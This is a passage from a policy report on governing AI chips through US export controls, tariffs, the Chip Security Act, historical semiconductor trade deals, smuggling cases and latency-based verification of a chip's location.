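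The test suits a foundry because it requires only the die size and the process, which the foundry already knows. Adding up all the dies in a package also prevents a customer from avoiding the limit by splitting a large processor into several small dies and having them joined later. A customer could still buy many separately packaged chips, each just under the limit, and connect them on a board, though the result would be slower.

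The rule covers who receives a chip and doesn't regulate what is in it, but it is the closest existing model for a mandate at the foundry. BIS could presume that every large chip needs a licence unless the designer has shown that it carries an approved governance feature. The foundry would then refuse or report any chip without that proof.

The rule would still apply if production moved, because it covers foundries and packagers in general and reaches those abroad through the foreign direct product rule. With more foundries, though, BIS would have more companies to supervise, and a less careful one might accept an order that TSMC refused. Taiwan's own controls depend more on location. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list in June 2025, and its officials can enforce that listing inside TSMC's Taiwanese fabs, but they would have much less control over a fab in Arizona.

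### The H200 and the 25% tariff

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the money. The government could not simply charge Nvidia for the licences, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. Lawyers had raised both points in August, when Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its Chinese revenue from a weaker chip, the H20.

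The administration got around the problem with two measures in January 2026. First, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for China and began to judge them case by case, for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies. Blackwell's B200, at about 36,000, does not. An applicant has to:

- show that American customers can get enough of the chip, and that making it for China will not take foundry capacity from them;
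- ship no more than half as much to China as it has sold for use in the United States;
- show that the Chinese buyer screens the people who will use the chips, including those who connect remotely;
- have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips.

Second, on 14 January, Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow class of AI chips that includes the H200. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempted chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so the tariff fell mainly on chips imported only to be re-exported.

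An H200 for China would therefore go from Taiwan, where TSMC makes and packages it, to the United States for laboratory testing. Its importer would pay the 25% at the border, and the chip would then go on to China. The test had a separate purpose, but it also brought the chip into the United States, where the government could tax it as an import.

*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) traces the principle of serving American buyers first to Banks's GAIN AI Act, which passed the Senate in 2025. Congress left it out of the final defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it, but BIS adopted much of the idea. The licensing terms were still in place in December 2026 but applied to little trade. Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

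The tariff depends more than the other routes on where the chip is made. It would still apply if production moved from Taiwan to Japan, because the chip would still be imported. But if TSMC made, packaged and tested the chip in Arizona, the tariff would not apply, and the Constitution would prevent Congress from taxing the export instead. For now, dies made in Arizona still go to Taiwan for packaging, so the tariff would probably apply when the finished chips return. The testing condition would work whether the chips were finished in Arizona or Taiwan.

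A tariff could also promote governance features directly if the government exempted chips that have them. It would apply to chips entering the American market, which export controls do not cover, but not to chips made in the United States.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and for years the export rules did little to prevent this. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

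That brings in the data centre's operator, who may have bought the chips legally, and makes a chip's use matter as well as its destination. The location of the fab is irrelevant as long as the chip comes under US export rules. Enforcing the rule will be harder than writing it, because BIS needs to know who is renting the chips. A location check on a chip in Malaysia would confirm that the chip was there but would not identify the renter.

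### What the Chip Security Act would require

The routes described so far use powers that the government already has. The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to use those powers to find out whether exported AI chips have ended up in the wrong country. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered it as an amendment to the House's defence bill in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The final version may differ.

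The June text covers data-centre products classified as 3A090, 4A090 and a few related numbers. It leaves out central processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce would have to ensure that every covered product sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, has a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. In spite of the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

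- regular audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has permission to use the chips;
- regular declarations that no chips are missing, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable (an American company would have to keep secure control of the chips through to disposal);
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server, using software or firmware;
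- some other method that gives Commerce significant confidence.

Only the signals require the chip itself to do anything. Commerce could carry out the Act without putting governance features in any chips if it let Microsoft file declarations for its data centres abroad and sent auditors to everyone else.

Rehman (2026), a writer without legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. A smuggler who knows the date could arrange to have the right number of chips on the shelves. Commerce could fix this in its regulations.

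The Act would give Commerce 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and late December 2027. The first review of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later. Commerce would then have up to two years to require them, so a stronger mechanism might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

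The deadlines were shorter in the original bill, and much else has changed since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025):

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the chip needs | Location verification | Any accepted mechanism, including audits and declarations |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Licence holders must report credible information promptly | The final rule "may include" a duty to report |
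| Stronger mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may require them |
| Smuggled chips | Study of ways to change how they function | No such study |
| Who must supply records | Licence holders | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing exported chips |
| Waiver | None | Available if the rules unduly burden American competitiveness and Commerce makes two further findings |

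The reporting duty weakened at a late stage. In the committee's text of March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" one, but by June the text said only that the rule "may" include one. If the rule leaves it out, a company whose location check failed might have no obligation under the Act to tell BIS. Commerce could still keep a register of every exported chip, with its location and user, but the Act would not require one.

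Much of the early opposition was to the bill's study of ways to alter smuggled chips, which has since been dropped. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that the study would in effect lead manufacturers to install a kill switch, which an attacker might use against hospitals or power plants. The original bill did not order a kill switch, but the worry was reasonable because Commerce would have had to require any method it judged appropriate.

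The June amendment addresses this by listing things the Act does not direct Commerce to do. The list includes requiring anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), and requiring location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Act therefore does not direct Commerce to require offline licensing, limits on the silicon or any on-die feature for checking location.

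CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, goes too far in claiming that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause only prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require them. The same list preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under the 2018 Act, so a future administration wanting a kill switch could try to use those, though without any support from Congress.

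The list also exempts companies that fabricate chips without designing them. TSMC would not have to provide a mechanism, although Commerce could ask it for records. Designers such as Nvidia would be responsible instead, so the Act would work equally well with a fab in Taiwan, Japan or Texas. However, the Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, and it takes its definitions of "export" and "reexport" from the 2018 Act. A chip going directly from Taiwan to Germany would therefore probably be covered only if it already came under US export rules, through the foreign direct product rule or some other connection.

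Critics also worry that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to the US government. CSIS compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, and suggests that buyers may turn to suppliers who seem more neutral. CAIS Action Fund replies that verification would let the United States sell more chips abroad, because the alternative is to block sales to countries with a smuggling problem. The Act gives this argument some support by asking Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. The risk of losing customers looks small while nearly every competing AI chip outside China is also American. It looks larger if that changes, which is the situation the waiver is meant for.

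### From the first bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Huizenga introduced the Act in May 2025. CSIS objected that the six-month deadline was far too short, because a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. Later drafts allowed a year and made it possible to comply without changing the chip. In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an amendment, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), to attach the Act to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law.

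The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needed to be confident that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

Supporters then turned again to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A news report that Banks's office republished as *Tech* (2026) said in July that the Senate's version would take in the Chip Security Act along with two other bills. The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. The AI Overwatch Act would turn BIS's present limits on chip sales into law:

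- It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, down from two years in an earlier draft.
- Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not divert foundry capacity, reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access.
- Congress would have 30 days to block a licence.

The certification concerns foundry capacity anywhere in the world, so Commerce would have to consider fabs in Taiwan or Japan as well as Arizona. Commerce could also give the certification more easily when foundries had spare capacity.

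Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Democrats voted in July against opening debate on the Senate's defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips, namely its cost and the war with Iran. The full House passed its own version on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

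Negotiators were still working on a joint text in the autumn. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, was the last obstacle to the chip measures. He endorsed them on 3 December, shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and expected to release the text within days.

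The Senate had not yet voted. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), published on 7 December, reports that Banks urged his colleagues to pass the defence bill without delay.

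## What semiconductor trade deals have been able to enforce

The United States can impose export controls without a foreign government's consent, but it has also made deals in which other governments promise to change how their companies make, buy or sell chips. Some of those promises worked much better than others. None of the deals' published texts requires a feature inside a chip. A future deal could, so it is useful to know which terms governments have managed to enforce.

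### The 1986 arrangement with Japan

The best-documented deal concerns memory chips. In 1978 American companies had about 70% of the market for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. By 1986 they had 20% and Japanese companies had about 75%, according to Irwin's *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (1996). The memory market shrank by 60% in the 1985 slump, and every American company that sold DRAM to others left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron.

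American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of dumping, which here meant selling abroad for less than the chips cost to make. They also accused Japan of shutting out foreign chips. The evidence was mixed. Irwin points out that Japanese companies were losing money too, and that falling demand explained about three-quarters of the drop in American revenues. But American officials looked certain to impose anti-dumping duties, so Japan signed a deal on 2 September 1986 to avoid them.

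The main text is GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), the copy that Washington filed under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that then governed most world trade. Japan made three main promises:

- Its companies would stop selling chips in the United States for less than "fair value", a minimum price that the US Commerce Department worked out for each company every quarter.
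- Its government would monitor costs and prices to prevent dumping in other countries too.
- It would help foreign companies sell more chips in Japan.

The Arrangement gives no figure for the third promise, but a side letter, secret at the time, does. The archive The World and Japan has put it online as *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In the letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, and agreed that this was achievable. But the letter also made the result depend on competition and the foreign companies' own sales efforts, so Japan could deny that it had guaranteed anything.

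### Monitoring prices company by company

Japanese exporters had to report their costs and export prices, product by product, to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). The form had 35 entries, including production and packaging costs, freight, insurance and rebates. If the United States believed a company was selling chips on the American market below fair value, it could demand talks, which would last at most 14 days unless both sides agreed to continue. The United States could also open a new dumping case, and Japan would then encourage the company to hand over the data it had given MITI.

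Sales to other countries were harder to police because the United States could not collect duties at their borders. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors* (1988), the report of a panel that later judged the scheme, describes how MITI monitored exports to countries that together bought 97% of Japan's exported chips. MITI had no legal power to forbid low prices, but exporters already needed licences under CoCom, the Western system for keeping sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. From November 1986, MITI also used the licence applications to check prices.

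In January 1987 MITI lowered the value at which a shipment needed a licence from ¥1 million to ¥50,000 (a little over $300 at the time). Applications almost doubled, and some took months to process.

A company that withheld its prices or lied about them risked a fine or up to six months in prison. If it honestly reported selling far below cost, MITI could only express concern, although Irwin notes that the licences of uncooperative companies could face unexpected delays. MITI also published quarterly demand forecasts and pressed companies to cut production to match. Such cuts would raise prices everywhere, but many companies were slow to make them.

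### The 1987 tariffs and the GATT ruling

The United States gave Japan until 28 February 1987 to stop the dumping. The Commerce Department then found that Japanese companies were selling DRAM in other countries at an average of 59.4% of fair value, and EPROMs, chips that keep their contents without power, at 63.6%. On 17 April President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, citing the dumping and the lack of progress on foreign chip sales in Japan. He chose goods such as televisions and power tools and spared the memory chips that American computer makers needed.

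The tariffs made MITI's job easier. According to Irwin, some reports suggested that its officials were secretly pleased, because Japanese companies now had a reason to follow their directives. The United States lifted some of the tariffs later in 1987 as dumping declined, but it kept those on $165 million of goods because of the dispute over access to the Japanese market.

Memory prices rose, although recovering demand was partly responsible. Singapore told the GATT panel that its manufacturers were paying at least $2.70 for DRAM chips that had cost $1.80 before the deal, and were waiting up to three months for deliveries that used to take four to six weeks.

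The European Community complained to GATT that the deal between Japan and the United States had raised prices for European buyers, who had no say in it. Japan answered that its requests to companies were not legally binding and that the companies were limiting exports in their own interest.

The panel ruled against Japan in March 1988. Article XI of GATT forbids most restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes. The panel decided that an informal measure also counts as a restriction if companies have enough reason to obey it and it depends essentially on government action. MITI's requests, price reports and forecasts together met both conditions. The panel also ruled that licence delays of up to three months were restrictions in themselves. But it found no evidence that Japan's efforts to increase foreign sales favoured American companies over others.

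Japan had already separated price checks from licensing in November 1987. Raghavan (1989) reported in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* that Japan would from then on collect export prices only after the chips had left the country. MITI could still detect cheap sales but no longer delay them.

Article XI is still part of world trade law, so a government that agreed to restrict chip exports today could not avoid the rule just by asking its companies informally to limit them. The United States defends its current chip controls under a national security exception, which would have been difficult to apply to a price floor for memory chips.

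### The 20% target and the companies outside the deal

The two governments could not agree on the foreign share, even though the 20% target seems easy to check. While they were negotiating a successor to the 1986 deal, Tech Monitor reported that Japan put the share at 19% and the United States put it at 13%. Japan counted the chips that IBM shipped to its Japanese subsidiary, and the United States did not.

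The successor deal of 1991 moved the deadline to the end of 1992 and said the 20% was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. It also dropped the rules against dumping in the United States. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other American computer makers had organised against those rules after memory prices rose sharply.

Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% in the fourth quarter of 1992, more than a year after the original deadline. In 1984 American companies had held 11%. Irwin credits the increase mostly to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to a greater American presence in Japan. He finds little evidence for the main alternative explanation, that Japan had begun to need more of the chips Americans made best. MITI could apply this pressure because a few large companies bought many of the chips. In March and May 1987, it called in the ten largest users and asked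 them to buy more from abroad.

The price rules mostly helped companies that Washington had not meant to help. Japanese makers reportedly earned $1.2 billion from one type of DRAM in 1988 alone, which they could spend on research and better products. American companies that had left the DRAM business did not resume production. Motorola instead bought finished dies from Toshiba, packaged them in Malaysia and imported them under its own name, which avoided the anti-dumping duties.

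South Korean companies gained too, because the restraints did not cover them and high prices made it easier for them to enter the market. Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker in 1992. Samsung and SK Hynix, another Korean company that entered the market in the 1980s, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. A rule that made AI chips more expensive or less attractive could help companies it did not cover in the same way.

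### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom, whose licences MITI had borrowed, was a much older and broader deal. It began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from communist countries, and each member enforced the lists through its own export laws. A company usually needed every member's consent to sell a listed item to those countries, so the United States could block a German or Japanese sale.

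CoCom had no treaty, no inspectors and no penalties of its own. It depended on each member government to check its exporters' declarations. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg of Norway supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a simpler model allowed under the rules. An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong.

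After the case became public in 1987, the US Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan strengthened its export law in November 1987, again in response to the threat of losing American sales, since the deal itself could not force the change.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Members still agree on a common list of items to control, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale, and none can veto another's exports. A member that refuses a licence for a sensitive item tells the others, but another member may approve a similar sale if it informs the group.

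But any member can veto changes to the list, because they require consensus. This became a serious problem after Russia, a member, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and several other members began adopting matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology without waiting for Russia to agree.

CoCom's lists defined controlled goods by their performance, such as a computer's speed or a machine's cutting precision, and Wassenaar's lists do the same. Neither arrangement has required manufacturers to build governance features into chips.

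### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

Wassenaar's list includes EUV lithography machines, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export one. The Dutch government approved a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018. American officials objected, and when the licence expired in mid-2019 the government did not renew it. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

The refusal was easy to enforce because the Dutch government had to watch only one company. ASML sells fewer than 50 EUV machines a year, and each fills dozens of shipping containers and needs ASML's engineers to install and maintain it, so a hidden sale would be almost impossible. The United States could also apply pressure because the machines' light sources come from San Diego.

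Older lithography machines were a harder case. They use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and China was already buying many of them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment to China, which put its own manufacturers at a disadvantage while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Outsiders can judge it only by the national rules that followed:

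- Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The rule does not single out China, but it makes exports to friendly countries easier.
- The Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September 2023.
- The United States extended its own controls to some slightly older ASML machines in October 2023, if they contained any American parts and were going to certain advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands took over the licensing of those models in September 2024.

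Chinese fabs had months to prepare for the rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49% a year later, as ASML filled old orders and Chinese companies stocked up. The rules could stop future shipments but not remove machines already in China. They also don't regulate chip design, so a fab that receives a licensed machine may use it to make chips with or without a governance feature.

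### The Gulf chip deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia want American AI chips for large new data centres, and the United States wants to keep the chips from reaching China. It agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the UAE in May 2025. In November the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the first large sales, allowing G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

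Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that BIS would monitor their compliance. The department did not publish the requirements, which might include location checks by the chips themselves, or only guards, inventories and written reports. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (Middle East Institute, 2026) called for the department to publish them as part of a clear plan for chip exports to the Gulf. Until it does, nobody outside the deals can tell whether the buyers are complying or whether another country could copy the terms.

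The UAE soon got easier terms. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reported on 10 July that the UAE government, G42 and its affiliate Core42 no longer needed licences for AI chips. American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI, no longer needed them either. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that, under the new rule, the approval given to the UAE government does not extend to state-owned corporations or contractors.

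The rule frees G42 and Core42 from having to apply for a licence, but they will lose their eligibility unless they become American companies by 10 April 2027, according to the law firm Skadden, which quotes the rule. (*Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives the date as 6 April.) That deadline is easy to check, but becoming American companies would not prove where their chips are. BIS also gave up the chance to attach new conditions each time G42 orders more chips.

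Saudi Arabia was treated differently. Morrison Foerster reports that the BIS rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia's group, which the UAE had left in July. The rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

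*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the export control system. The threat of these penalties gives governments a reason to police their own data centres, much as the 1987 tariffs gave MITI's requests more force. BIS would still need evidence that chips had gone missing or that Chinese companies were renting them.

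### The US–Taiwan deal

The Gulf deals trade chips for security promises. The deal that the United States and Taiwan announced on 15 January 2026 trades lower tariffs for new factories. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment* lists the main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI.
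- Taiwan will provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees to help its companies invest there.
- The United States will limit its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. It had been 20%.
- A Taiwanese company building a new chip plant in the United States can import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 tariffs, the type that Trump had put on some AI chips a day earlier. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

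Suppose a company plans an American fab that can process 20,000 wafers a month. It could import the output of 50,000 wafers a month tariff-free during construction, and 30,000 after completion. During construction, imports above the quota would face a lower tariff than other countries' chips. Because the quota falls when the fab opens, the company would have to start another fab to keep its tariff-free imports at the old level. It might also delay completion to keep the larger quota, which is presumably why that quota lasts only for an approved construction period.

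These terms were not final in January. Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment* (2026) noted that the governments had not released the full text, and Focus Taiwan quoted Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, as saying that the final chip tariffs and quotas were still unsettled. In February the two governments reached a broader trade agreement. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* confirmed the 15% rate and promised Taiwan preferential treatment on chips. Taiwan still had to send the agreement to its legislature. Neither government's summary mentions a governance feature.

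The investment promise is hard to enforce because the Commerce Department's summary does not name the companies, set a deadline or explain which investments count as new. The department credits the deal for TSMC's latest expansion in Arizona, but TSMC also had a business reason to expand, since its customers wanted more AI chips than it could make.

The tariff quotas are more precise, but they matter only if companies would otherwise pay a significant tariff, and in January most AI chips for American data centres were exempt. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Adopts a Dual-Track Approach to Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) described the possibility of much broader chip tariffs after negotiations, with reductions for companies that invest in the United States. The threat of these broader tariffs gives the quotas most of their value. In February 2026 the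 Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise them, but this left the threat of chip tariffs in place because they rest on a different law, Section 232.

### Governance features as conditions of sale

For the enforceable terms, officials had only a few companies to watch and could count something that was hard to fake, and the other side would lose more than it gained from a breach.

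| Term | Who had to comply | What officials could count | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price floors, 1986 | Japanese chip exporters | Costs and prices that companies reported themselves | US duties and tariffs |
| 20% foreign share, 1986 | Japanese chip buyers | Foreign sales, though the governments disagreed on the total | US tariffs |
| CoCom | Exporters in 17 countries | Licensed exports, if companies described them honestly | None of its own; US sanctions in the Toshiba case |
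| Wassenaar | Exporters in 42 countries | Licences that each member grants or refuses | None |
| Refusal of EUV machines | ASML | Machines shipped | Dutch penalties; possible loss of American parts |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | G42 and Humain | Chips delivered; other measures unpublished | Loss of future chips |
| US–Taiwan quotas, 2026 | Taiwanese chipmakers | Capacity of American plants | Tariffs on imports above the quota |

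Withholding EUV machines did best on all three counts, Wassenaar did worst, and the 1986 deal fell in between. The deal's penalty was strong, but MITI had to rely on figures from the companies it was checking and had little power to punish those that sold too cheaply. The American tariffs also punished Japanese makers of televisions and power tools for what chipmakers had done.

A governance feature could provide the reliable count that several of these deals lacked. A workshop held by RAND, an American research organisation, found that such features may be most useful as conditions in international sales deals. A foreign buyer that badly wants chips has a reason to accept a location check, and the seller knows exactly which chips the deal covers. If G42 bought 35,000 GPUs on that condition, for example, officials could request a signed reply from each GPU every week, instead of relying on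 the company's own count, and hold back the next shipment if too many replies were missing.

This would also avoid the long wait for a new chip design, at least for simple features. Blackwell GPUs can already sign messages, so a deal could require the necessary firmware before delivery. Limiting how the chips work together, or metering how much computation they perform, might need a new design, which one buyer's order would rarely justify.

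The threat of withholding chips weakens once the buyer has enough of them or can get good ones elsewhere. A contract with deliveries spread over several years would therefore be easier to enforce than a single large shipment. Each deal would also cover only its own buyer. The two Gulf approvals total 70,000 chips, fewer than a single leading developer may use in one cluster, so it would take many such deals to bring a large share of the world's AI computing power under the same condition.

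## Verifying where a chip is

Smugglers usually start with legally imported chips. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the common method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in Malaysia or another third country takes delivery, relabels the GPUs and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000.

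The way chips are usually sold makes this easier. In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Most of these chips also come from factories outside the United States, so American officers have less opportunity to intercept them. They would have more opportunity with chips packaged in Arizona and exported from there.

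### Estimates and prosecutions

Court cases and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Feldgoise. Adding up the chips in those schemes gives a minimum for the number smuggled. Researchers at CNAS and at Epoch AI, a research group, have built statistical models to estimate the total. The results depend heavily on how much smuggling remains hidden. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 if they had missed half the trade and 1 million if they had missed 90% of it.

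*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan 2025) gives CNAS's early estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024 as 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to 1 million. CNAS later published a middle estimate of 140,000. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund) uses the same number and values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. Tavenner cites a more recent estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Taken at face value, these figures mean that smuggling more than doubled in 2025, but part of the increase may come from differences between the estimation models.

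The known cases vary greatly in size:

- In early 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million. Transformer links the charges to evidence that chips were going to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.
- In November 2025 US prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 GPUs to China.
- In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.
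- In March 2026 the department charged three people with diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, as the Russian agency Sputnik reported, citing NBC News.

At $36,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, or 15% of the two-year estimate. The true number would be lower, because servers contain other expensive parts. Prosecutors in that case also allege that the group set out dummy servers for inspectors after the real ones had gone to China.

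Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American agents secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk. This method covers only shipments that someone already suspects. A check that uses the chip itself could cover every chip and continue for years after delivery.

### Measuring distance with a timed reply

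The check takes three steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place generates a random number, called a challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and uses the chip's public key to check the signature.

The number has to be random so that the owner cannot have the chip sign it in advance and store the answer closer to the server. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

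d ≤ c(T − t)/2

Here d is the distance from the server to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second), T is the round-trip time, and t is the shortest time in which the chip can process the challenge. The formula divides by two because the signal travels there and back. Every millisecond of delay therefore adds 150 km to the possible distance.

If engineers set t too high, the chip could be farther away than the formula allows. For example, if they assume that the chip needs three milliseconds to sign but it needs only one, it could be 300 km beyond the calculated limit. Setting t to zero always avoids this error but gives a larger circle.

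Suppose a server in Singapore is checking a chip that should also be in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there could not reply in under 17 milliseconds, the time light takes to make the round trip. In practice the reply would take longer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds, and real cables do not run in straight lines.

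If the chip's reply takes four milliseconds after subtracting t, the chip is within 600 km of the server. That rules out all of China but not Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, so the owner could have moved the chip to Malaysia without failing the check.

A regulator could draw a smaller circle by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, but an owner with a faster connection could then make a chip appear closer than it is. Microwave links, for example, carry signals at almost the full speed of light. Calibrating the check on ordinary internet delays would be riskier still, because a private line avoids much of the congestion and indirect routing that slow normal traffic.

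Sites near a border are harder to check, as these approximate distances show:

| Server in | Nearest part of mainland China | Distance | Minimum round trip at light speed | Minimum in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan island | 2,000 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |
| Tokyo | Jilin province | 1,100 km | 7 ms | 11 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi region | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |

A server in Hanoi would need to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to show that the chip was not across the border. Delays in network equipment or small variations in signing time could easily push the reply past that limit, so a chip that really was in Hanoi might fail the check. Putting the server in or beside the chip's data centre would help. Using several servers would also help, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where all the circles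 overlap.

### The 2024 design and its accuracy

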